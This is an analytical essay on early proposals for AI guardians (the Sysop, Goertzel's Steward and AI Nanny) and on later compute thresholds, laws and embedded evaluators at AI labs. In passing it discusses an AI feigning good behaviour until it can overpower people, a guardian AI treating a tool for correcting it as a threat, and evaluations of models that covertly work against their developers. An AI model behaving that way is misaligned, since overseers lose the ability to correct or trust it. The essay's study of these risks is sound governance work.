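In March 2001, Jim Fehlinger asked what would happen if the Sysop changed in some unforeseen way after an immense time, and whether its clients could abandon it together. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would program the AI to remain a Sysop. He said that if the arrangement broke down, the AI would see that being a Sysop no longer served Friendliness and would give up the role, and people could then leave.

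This covers a failure of the arrangement, but Fehlinger was also asking about a failure of the AI, and an AI whose judgement has gone wrong may not notice that it has. While the Sysop was working, it could hardly let people leave its reach, since some of them might set up the kind of tyranny it existed to prevent.

By the middle of 2002 Yudkowsky had stopped discussing the Sysop and regretted having "raised the damn subject", because it distracted people from the principles of Friendly AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he proposed instead that the AI start by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. Blocking an outcome would take less agreement than bringing one about. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per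 cent. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt had to "fail visibly and safely".

This is an improvement, because the AI does nothing when the answer is unclear. However, nobody could check the calculation by asking people, since it concerns what they would want after changes that have not happened. Yudkowsky later wrote, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, that he pictured a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and vanish once it was no longer needed. The AI would presumably still decide when it was no longer needed.

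### Goertzel's Steward

Goertzel doubted that anyone could make Yudkowsky's kind of AI. An AI that keeps rewriting itself may lose the values it started with, and he suspected that anything as complicated as human decency would be among the first it lost. Simple, abstract principles seemed to him more likely to survive, and he proposed "Voluntary Joyous Growth", which means maximising happiness, growth and choice. Nobody had a self-modifying AI on which to test the idea.

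Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, considered an AI that would not rewrite itself. He feared that destroying all life on Earth would become so easy that someone would eventually do it. He did not expect people to renounce useful technology, and he thought safeguards could work only in a worldwide police state, which rebels would learn to evade. He thought an AI might run such a system better than people could. He called this AI "AI Big Brother" or, more politely, the Singularity Steward.

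The Steward would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and depend on them for its survival. It would aim to keep itself and humanity much as they were, apart from improvements such as less disease and hunger. It would try to become more intelligent only if it faced an outside threat, such as an alien invasion. It would mainly search enormous amounts of surveillance data for people developing dangerous technologies. It might also scan everyone's brain in real time for thoughts about murder, molecular assemblers or self-modifying AI. In an extreme case, it might alter the brains of rebellious AI researchers, something Yudkowsky had called evil two years earlier.

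This would be frightening even if the scanner were very accurate. In a world of six billion people, a scanner that wrongly flagged one person in a million each day would flag about 6,000 innocent people daily. It would also have to flag as suspects the researchers most able to find a flaw in the Steward, because they would be thinking about how to build something better.

Goertzel still thought that life under a Steward might be close to utopia. People free from poverty and war could live in small city-states, each with its own way of life, and pursue mathematics, music and art. He mentioned Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, in which robots care about human happiness but disregard human will, and argued that a Steward could value free will at least as highly as happiness.

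### Two vetoes on change

The Steward was meant to experiment slowly with risky technologies, alongside selected human scientists, rather than stop progress permanently. Its code would allow a move toward a "Transcension", Goertzel's term for a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, only if both the Steward and the vast majority of humans agreed.

This proposal gives ordinary people more say than any other of the period, including Hibbard's, which relied on elected governments. But the Steward can refuse consent, and its builders have given it the goal of keeping things the same. It would choose the scientists and could watch everything they did, so it would influence what the public knew when voting. An overly cautious Steward might never consent, and people would have no lawful way to replace it.

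Goertzel also described a version called the "Global Brain Mindplex", in which an AI would continuously collect the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into deeper ones and feed the results back. People would then respond with new thoughts. He hoped this would produce more rational and ethical institutions than people had managed alone. The AI would still decide how to combine the opinions, and once people had spent years absorbing its conclusions, their agreement would be weaker evidence that it was right.

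He recognised that politics might ruin the plan, because the most likely builder of a Steward was "some particular power bloc" pursuing its own interests. He thought this could be avoided if the world's political systems became more rational and ethical, or if a small, well-intentioned group built the Steward first. The group could be an international team of scientists, or people working inside the United Nations or a national government. But the American government might take over a small group's invention, as Hibbard expected it to do in SIAI's case.

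### Research first, then a choice

Goertzel did not recommend building the Steward straight away. He proposed a procedure for deciding whether to build it:

1. Researchers study AI below the human level as fast as they carefully can, before nanotechnology or genetic engineering becomes dangerous.
2. They present their findings to the public and teach as many people as possible what is at stake.
3. If self-improving AI then looks too dangerous, they build a Steward and proceed slowly. If the danger looks acceptable beside the others, they build self-improving AI as fast as possible, and design its ethics into it.

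Whatever the choice, his last instruction was to hope for the best.

It is sensible to experiment before choosing an institution, and no other proposal of the time made the choice depend on experiments. Goertzel wanted to learn whether an AI's values survive repeated self-modification. But even if a simple system keeps its values, researchers may learn little from it about a system far more intelligent than themselves. Goertzel conceded that such evidence would be of limited value.

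He also did not say who would make the choice. He opposed leaving it to one person or a tiny team, was unsure about the American-style democratic process that Hibbard favoured, and left the question for another essay. He thought nobody could guarantee that people who wished to go on living as they were would be able to. Researchers could therefore lie about this, go ahead against most people's will, or persuade people that the risk was worth taking, which was the option he chose.

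### The AI Nanny

Seven years later Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, returned to the Steward under a new name and with a time limit. He had come to think that Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment would need something like it, because government agencies were too slow to enforce the rules. The AI Nanny would have:

- intelligence above the human level, roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes
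- connections to worldwide surveillance systems, both online and physical
- control of a huge number of robots, and links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings
- an explicit set of goals, and a mechanism for choosing the actions most likely to achieve them
- strong inhibitions against changing those goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence
- instructions to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of common goods
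- instructions to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to do its work
- a strong inhibition against actions with results that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about the action in advance
- instructions to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals
- instructions to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

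Most of his case rested on trends. He argued that nobody could halt technology, that mass destruction would require ever less money and skill, and that people would become less and less able to monitor it. He added that permanent limits on technology were undesirable, and that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of SIAI disputed the claim that a Nanny AI would be easier to build. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, reports their argument that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel was partly right, since an AI that does not rewrite itself avoids the danger of losing its goals through rewriting. But its builders would still have to specify those goals correctly, and the Nanny would control the world's robots while it pursued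 them. Goertzel called this "a tough problem" and relied on the instruction to listen to critics. He admitted that the Nanny might misinterpret that instruction too. It might, for instance, classify a tool for correcting it as a technology that threatened its work.

He also wrote that the task would be harder if designers had a weak understanding of how their AI represented things. He expected advanced AI to have explicit goals that engineers could read and edit. The leading systems of the 2020s are large neural networks, which their developers only partly understand. By his test, they would be poorly suited to being Nannies.

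Goertzel thought a Nanny might be possible in "a couple decades" of concentrated effort. A reader objected in a comment on the article that someone else would be building a rival AI in the meantime, perhaps a warlike one. The Nanny could prevent such projects only after it existed, so its builders, like SIAI, would have to finish before their rivals.

### Two hundred years without a mistake

Goertzel admitted that 200 years was an arbitrary figure, but we can use it to estimate how reliable the Nanny would have to be. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of going badly wrong each year, the chance of it doing so within 200 years would be about 18 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, its builders would have to reduce the annual risk to about 1 in 20,000. Goertzel replied only "Oops" to the possibility that someone might discover a fatal flaw soon after the launch, with no way to undo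 it.

The time limit is also less reassuring than it looks, because the Nanny would hand power to another AI rather than to people. If nobody had learned to build a safe successor by the end of its term, the Nanny would have to either hand power to an unsafe one or disobey its instructions. Goertzel suggested relaunching the Nanny for another couple of centuries. By then every government and company would have depended on it for generations, and a human alternative might no longer exist. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also allowed for a Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity forever, which conflicts with his premise that permanent limits are undesirable.

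To show that the surveillance was feasible, he cited David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*, which describes a future where everyone can see what everyone else is doing. Brin hoped that ordinary people would be able to watch the powerful as well. People could point cameras at the Nanny's robots, but they would have little idea what the Nanny was planning if its intelligence was as far above theirs as theirs is above that of apes.

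### Who could authorise it

Goertzel acknowledged that installing a Nanny would require something like a world government. Either the most powerful states would have to cooperate far more closely than they did, or one party would have to impose the Nanny without asking the others. He thought both were conceivable. If governments could cooperate that closely, they might also be able to run an inspection agency, whose mistakes people could correct. If one party imposed the Nanny, everyone else would have good reason to regard it as a weapon and to attack before it was finished.

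Critics also feared that the developers would secretly program the Nanny to obey them. He replied that this would endanger the developers, since others might capture and torture them to get the password. He also thought an open, international and democratic project would make a secret override less likely. The second answer is better, but such a project would be slow, and publishing its methods would help its competitors.

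The instruction to avoid what a strong majority would oppose makes the Nanny somewhat democratic, but it protects majorities. A small religious community or an unpopular group of scientists would have been safer under the Sysop, which was supposed to protect each individual from coercion, whatever the majority wanted. Goertzel accepted that his plan was "odious", but said the same of government and asked critics for a realistic alternative that was less odious.

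Goertzel's later writing put more weight on openness. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015) argued that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often exaggerated the danger from advanced AI, and criticised the idea of a small group developing it in secret as elitist. Yudkowsky moved in the opposite direction and now urges a worldwide ban on superintelligence. A pseudonymous blogger recalls in *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) that when he presented the Sysop at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001, five people attended.

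## Why the early authors disagreed

Most of the early authors agreed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and several of them argued on the same mailing lists, but their proposals had little in common. Although the Foresight Guidelines and Bostrom's case for force concerned nanotechnology, the table includes them because they belong to the same debate.

| Author and year | Body proposed | Functions | Who controls it | Enforcement |
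|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Treaties to give up dangerous research, and an oath for scientists | Standards, inspecting | Governments and the scientific profession | Scrutiny of companies, reports from colleagues |
| Foresight Institute, 2000 | Professional guidelines | Standards | Developers | Loss of access to tools, patents and markets |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | SIAI, a research charity | Knowledge, standards, building | Its own researchers | Persuasion only |
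| Yudkowsky, 2001 | The Sysop, an AI | Inspecting, enforcing | The AI | Harmful acts become impossible |
| Bostrom, 2002 | International security framework | Inspecting, enforcing | States, or one strong coalition | Pressure, then military force |
| Hibbard, 2003 | National regulator and government AI project | Standards, inspecting, enforcing, building | An elected government | Licences, embedded inspectors, chips that need a certificate |
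| Posner, 2004 | Federal review board | Knowledge, enforcing | Experts | Orders forbidding research |
| Goertzel, 2004 | The Singularity Steward, an AI | Knowledge, inspecting, enforcing | The AI, with a human veto on the largest changes | Worldwide surveillance |
| Hughes, 2007 | Transnational agencies | Knowledge, inspecting, enforcing | Governments | Sanctions, then military force |
| AAAI panel, 2009 | Research and outreach, but no new body | Knowledge | AI researchers | None |

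Yudkowsky appears twice in this report, for a charity that had no authority and for an AI that would have had power over everyone. He left enforcement to the AI because he did not believe any human institution could do it. Four beliefs explain most of the differences between him and the others.

### How fast AI would arrive

On 23 May 2003, two weeks into the argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, Goertzel suggested that the two sides were talking about different futures. In one, a radical insight into AI design leads to a system that improves itself, and takeoff is hard. In the other, researchers approach real AI gradually, and takeoff is soft. Government regulation and careful peer review are "potentially relevant" only in the second. He thought Hibbard was exploring the safeguards that a soft takeoff would allow, while much of what SIAI wrote applied better to a hard one.

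Hibbard more or less accepted this. He replied that if events moved too fast for the public and the government to react, nobody needed to worry about regulation, because it would come too late. He thought real machine intelligence was decades away because of what he called the grounding problem. He wrote that a program could not reason intelligently about horses unless it connected the word "horse" with the sight, sound, smell and feel of horses, and that no research at the time was making real progress on this. His estimate has held up better than his reason for it, since language models that learned mostly from text now reason quite well about horses. He also expected a slow takeoff after real machine intelligence arrived, because hard technical problems would probably remain and the machines would need a lot of time to learn.

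Goertzel's own forecast was a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring. Seven years later, in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010), he set out SIAI's argument that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably take off hard and leave no room for humans. He thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he did not. Yet the following year he proposed the AI Nanny, a machine guardian, because he thought mass destruction was getting cheaper and government agencies were too slow to prevent it. Takeoff speed therefore cannot fully explain the disagreement.

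The line between hard and soft is also less clear than the 2003 exchange suggests. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field's proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) counted even a takeoff of a few years as hard, because society might need longer than that to react. They added that a takeoff could begin softly and turn hard. Suppose AI does its share of AI research almost instantly, and only the human share takes time. If humans still do half the work, research goes twice as fast as when they did all of it, which may not alarm anyone. Once they do only 1 per cent, it goes 100 times as fast. A regulator used to the first stage could react far too slowly to the second.

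### How much computing power AI would need

In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew how much computing power it would take to build an AI, and that the answer probably depended on how clever the researchers were. He argued that the intelligence people need to build an AI starts far above the human level and slowly falls as computers improve, until it reaches the level of the most capable project of the day. The usual view was that AI would appear when computing power reached a fixed threshold, the power of a human brain.

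If building advanced AI depends mainly on computing power, inspectors can measure computers and watch those near a threshold such as Hibbard's. They have nothing convenient to measure if it depends mainly on the builders' skill, because a brilliant group could succeed on a modest machine while a mediocre group failed on a huge one.

Even someone who preferred the first picture had to choose a threshold of computing power. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite two estimates of the brain's computing power: 10¹⁴ operations per second from Moravec and 10¹⁷ from Bostrom. Hibbard's guess for his threshold, 10¹⁵, lies between them. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer ran at about 10¹⁶, so a threshold at Moravec's figure would have covered the leading machines, while one at Bostrom's would have covered none. Sotala and Yampolskiy also warn that brain estimates and computer ratings use different units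 that nobody can convert reliably, which makes the choice harder.

How much surveillance an institution needed also depended on how easily AI could be built in secret. Hibbard conceded that somebody might hide the first intelligent machines, but he thought the secret wouldn't last, because their builders would probably live in a rich, open country with many whistleblowers. Hughes thought AI research needed no facility, so he wanted to monitor the world's computer networks. Goertzel's Steward was to watch everybody. So far the leading developers have needed enormous data centres, which supports Hibbard's view.

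### Whether an outsider could check an AI

Hibbard agreed that nobody could trace or predict an AI's detailed thoughts. He believed people could still predict that it would try to satisfy its values, so a regulator should focus on those. Beyond that, he wanted people to ensure only that the AI learned and reasoned accurately and had suitable teachers. These would be "well-adjusted people" who had passed the kind of screening used for those in charge of major weapons.

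Yudkowsky could imagine rules so simple that someone who did not understand intelligence could follow them and be safe, but he could not write them. He thought any guidelines he could write would protect a project only if its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them themselves. He also saw no chance of forcing Friendly AI on a developer who opposed it. If he was right, inspections would achieve very little, and the sensible course was to teach the theory to as many builders as possible, as SIAI was trying to do.

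Yudkowsky's objection that an AI might appear to work until it was strong enough to overpower people is a serious problem for Hibbard's inspectors. But SIAI's programmers would have seen the same good behaviour. They would have had an advantage over the inspectors only if they understood the design well enough to know the AI's goals without relying on its behaviour. Nobody had that understanding in 2003, and developers still do not have it for the large neural networks they build today.

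### Whom to trust

Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody deserved complete trust. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) wrote that history "vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals". He answered "Absolutely" when Yudkowsky extended the warning to the intentions and competence of governments.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about what was likely to go wrong. Hibbard was mainly afraid of selfish owners, and Yudkowsky of mistakes. Yudkowsky argued that people able to build a Friendly AI would also understand the benefits of cooperating, and would have "nothing to fight over". The people in charge need to be accountable if the danger is selfishness and competent if it is error, though a real project could suffer from both.

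Yudkowsky's own history is some of the best evidence against relying on a builder's judgement. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled realising in late 2002 that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have been fatal. He had made careful arguments for going ahead at full speed. He now thought that, given his ignorance, only refusing to proceed until he knew it was safe could have saved him. He also suspected that losing a race felt more real to many of his fellow researchers than killing everyone.

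This is a good argument for letting someone outside a project stop it, but Yudkowsky still opposed a regulator when he debated Hibbard in 2003, after he had changed his mind. He concluded instead that he was not ready to write code and had to work on the theory first, which protected the world only from his own project.

He had another reason to distrust officials. In 2001, when explaining why he did not want his theory made law, he wrote that asking for power over others because one has a bright idea stops working as soon as a second person does the same. The same reasoning counts against a charity that hopes to build the first superhuman AI, because other groups can have the same hope.

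### What happens when one belief changes

In May 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he was not worried about programs that had large social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves. If officials could also understand what the public was arguing about, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". These remarks suggest that he would have worried less about AI if he had not expected it to improve itself rapidly.

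If he still distrusted Congress and thought most AI researchers careless, but expected takeoff to last thirty years, SIAI would have much less reason to build an AI itself, because the first project to finish would no longer decide everyone's future. A badly designed AI would cause limited damage, a court could punish the company that made it, and legislators could amend a bad law. Checking designs would also become easier, because inspectors who had examined many failures would know better what to look for. A mediocre regulator would then be worth having, and SIAI would be one of several expert groups advising it.

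If Hibbard had expected a takeoff lasting a week, the frightened voters he was counting on would have had no time to demand an agency. He already thought a ban was impossible, so he could have argued for a regulator in advance, although he considered early regulation counterproductive, or supported the most careful builder he could find, which was roughly SIAI's position.

Takeoff speed explains less of the disagreement among people who favoured government action. Hibbard started with a national agency and Hughes with transnational ones mainly because they disagreed about how much harm an uncooperative country could do. Hibbard hoped that democracies would build advanced AI first, while Hughes did not trust individual governments to police themselves.

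### How a later survey judged the proposals

Sotala worked at MIRI, SIAI's successor, and Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville. They divided the proposals into actions by society, external restrictions on an AI, and ways to design its goals. They sorted the first group into doing nothing, integrating AI into society, regulating research, enhancing human abilities, and relinquishment.

They put the AAAI panel's scepticism under "do nothing", along with Posner's view that dedicated efforts could wait, although they listed his review board under regulation. Ignoring the risk completely, they argued, is justified only if one is confident that advanced AI is very remote, that it poses no major danger, that hardly any useful work is possible yet, or that human extinction would not matter. They compared the risk with that of an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation. If one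 happens every 100,000 years, the chance in a given century is about 0.1 per cent, which people generally consider worth studying. They thought advanced AI was considerably more likely to arrive in that time. This is a good argument for research, but it is not strong enough to justify a costly agency.

Under integration, Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed the economist Robin Hanson, who wanted laws that both humans and AIs had an interest in upholding. Humans might then live like pensioners, who keep their property after they stop working. Sotala and Yampolskiy countered with the history of Britain's working horses. The number of horses fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than 2 million in 1924, because the wage at which all of them could have kept their jobs would not have paid for their feed. Sotala and Yampolskiy also thought integration could work only in a soft takeoff, and only if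 safe AIs helped to enforce the rules against unsafe ones. They preferred to work directly on building safe AIs, since anyone who could do that would already have solved the hardest part of the problem.

They did not consider relinquishment viable, because they knew of no general technology with many uses that people had given up for good. The environmentalist Bill McKibben had cited China, which abandoned seafaring in the 1400s, and Japan, which abandoned firearms in the 1600s. The survey notes that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. This is persuasive against a permanent ban, but less so against limits on hardware, which the survey also classes as relinquishment. The writer Gwern Branwen had pointed out, much as Hibbard had, that few factories make the chips, and a government could restrict those factories without giving up AI.

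Of the five social responses, Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation and human enhancement for the medium term. They thought running human minds on computers was the most promising enhancement, though they expected AI to overtake such minds eventually. They also favoured three technical measures: confining an AI, limiting it to answering questions, and giving it motives that make it easier to control. These measures could help a careful team but would not stop a careless one.

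Their support for regulation came with a long list of doubts:

- A single uncooperative country might cause a catastrophe.
- Limits in one country might encourage others to go faster.
- Industries would lobby for rules that suited them.
- Researchers who thought the fears exaggerated might obey only the letter of the law.
- Nobody had found a clear boundary between ordinary AI and the general kind.

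They supported regulation anyway, because countries had successfully regulated many other technologies and they thought an AI arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They did not know which form would work best.

The survey says Hibbard did not go into much detail, but it cites his 2005 paper and not the 2003 email with the threshold, licences and chip controls. It calls a treaty suggested by Wilson "possibly the most detailed" proposal. Under that treaty, a body of experts would decide whether a line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern", and if it did, states would have to regulate or temporarily ban it. Wilson's experts would have had to make the kind of judgement that Yudkowsky thought committees would get wrong, though Hibbard's threshold would at least have given them a number to start from.

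Sotala and Yampolskiy regarded more funding for research into safe AI as the main solution, which is unsurprising because Sotala worked at SIAI. Their support for regulation was more of a departure from SIAI's views, since SIAI had argued in 2001 that regulation would do more harm than good.

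## National rules, computing thresholds and inspectors since 2023

When Sotala and Yampolskiy published their survey in 2015, no country had a law that applied to AI systems based on the computing power behind them. Several governments have since written one, and two leading developers have agreed to let outside assessors work in their offices. Hibbard's 2003 draft combined a computing threshold, licences, embedded inspectors and controls on chips. All except the licences have a modern counterpart. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a company to ask permission before it trains an advanced AI.

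### Counting operations instead of speed

Hibbard's limit of 10¹⁵ operations per second applied to a machine's speed, whereas most rules since 2023 count the total operations used to train a model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set its threshold at 10²⁵, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) set its threshold at 10²⁶.

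Dividing the total by the speed makes the two kinds of limit comparable. A machine running at Hibbard's limit of 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years, to perform 10²⁵ operations. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which would take about ten years at Hibbard's limit.

The gap his draft left for slower machines matters less than it seemed, because training a leading model with present methods on a machine just under the limit would take longer than a lifetime.

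Hibbard's rule would today apply to a university laboratory with one or two of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas the EU's starts with projects that can afford a few thousand. To reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a developer needs an average speed of about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Chips rarely reach their rated speed in training. At 40 per cent of it, the job takes about 2,900 H100s and costs about $14 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour.

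Biden's order contained a second threshold, which was closer to Hibbard's because it measured speed. Anyone with a cluster of connected machines in one data centre capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. That speed is 100,000 times Hibbard's figure, and a cluster running at it performs 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | Time to reach it at 10¹⁵ per second | Status in December 2026 |
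|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's draft, 2003 | Speed of a learning machine | 10¹⁵ per second | Not applicable | Never adopted |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Training total | 10²⁶ | 3,170 years | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Speed of a cluster | 10²⁰ per second | Not applicable | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Training total | 10²⁵ | 317 years | In force |
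| SB 53, 2025 | Training total, including later modifications | 10²⁶ | 3,170 years | In force |

The total computation used to train a model is a better guide to what the model can do than the speed of the cluster, because a fast cluster may be used for other work, such as weather forecasting. But the total is harder to check. A data centre looks much the same whether it is training one large model or fifty small ones, so the regulator depends on the developer's records. Officials could estimate a cluster's speed from its electricity use and the invoices for its chips.

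Computing thresholds miss models that achieve more with less computation. A common estimate of the computation used in training is six times the number of parameters (adjustable values) the model uses at a time, multiplied by the number of word fragments it trains on. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. Its total is about 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, although the model came close to the best American models of the time on many tests. Hibbard had worried about this problem, giving the example of an AI project that needed only 10¹¹ operations per second.

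Training totals also leave out the computation a model uses after training. A company can run thousands of copies as agents, or let one copy work on a problem for hours, and get far more out of the model without raising the total.

### What a developer owes above the threshold

A company that uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train a model has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the "systemic risks" it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company may argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may apply the same rules to models below it. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. Hibbard's draft had no procedure for such changes, perhaps because he expected enforcement to be temporary. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that enforcement would be necessary only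 until the Singularity, when it would become the AIs' worry.

From August 2026 the Act also lets the Commission demand access to a model, require a company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Among the measures in force, these powers come closest to refusing a licence. But they mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe, so a model that a developer tests or uses only in its own laboratory may fall outside them. Hibbard's rule, by contrast, covered the machine whether or not anyone was selling its services.

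California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires less. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, which Joy's oath for scientists did not. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

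In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. He objected partly to its computing threshold, because a small specialised model may be as dangerous as a large one. The objection has some merit, but it also applies to SB 53.

SB 53 resembles the disclosure law that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. A court can determine whether a company is following the plan it published, but the law does not require the court to judge whether the plan would work.

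The federal government may try to get rid of such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department is also to withhold broadband funds from states whose rules conflict with national policy (Edwards 2026, *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws*).

### Government institutes and company standards

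Britain founded the first government AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. The institutes test advanced models, often before release, and develop testing methods. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model or delay its release. They do some of the publicly funded safety research that Hughes wanted, but general taxation pays for it instead of a special tax on the industry.

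In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary process in which the government examines the most advanced models before the public can use them. The order was apparently a reaction to the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the process works, because many of its details are confidential (Tucker, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, 2026).

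Developers write most of the detailed standards. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first "responsible scaling policy", in which it promised stronger safeguards as its models acquire more dangerous capabilities, and other companies followed. These policies are more specific than the Foresight Guidelines were, because each company tests its models for particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. However, each company can change its own policy.

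Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* gives an example. Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to define the fourth level of risk in detail before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under its third level of protection without having published the detailed warning signs for the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Both accounts can be true. The case illustrates that when standards are kept out of the law, developers can correct mistaken ones quickly, which is what Yudkowsky liked about the approach, but can also relax inconvenient ones just as quickly.

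A company also judges for itself whether a model has reached one of its thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside review like this can embarrass a company, but it does not trigger the safeguards.

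### Assessors inside the laboratories

METR also provides the closest counterpart to Hibbard's embedded inspectors. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may dispute those redactions in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

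According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, because regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority. A bank examiner represents an agency that can restrict the bank's business, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

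A separate METR study, which began before the embedded team started work, showed the effect of redactions. Researchers spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that they thought the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

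Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason, since a safety report that helped every developer go faster would defeat its purpose, but the public then has to take METR's word for the conclusion. METR's word is still more credible than the company's own, because METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although developers do give it free access to models.

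OpenAI's assessors have narrower terms. In September 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. Two months later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

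Under the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each person and decides on each request for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, but it will give a complete report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

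| | Who decides whether they enter | What they may publish | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's inspectors, 2003 | The law, as a condition of a licence | Not specified | Indirect, since designers had to convince them |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Its findings, with narrow redactions | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Two reports, with possible redactions | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Results on released models, with possible redactions | None |

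Critics have concentrated on the limits to the assessors' access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but noted that nobody was assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

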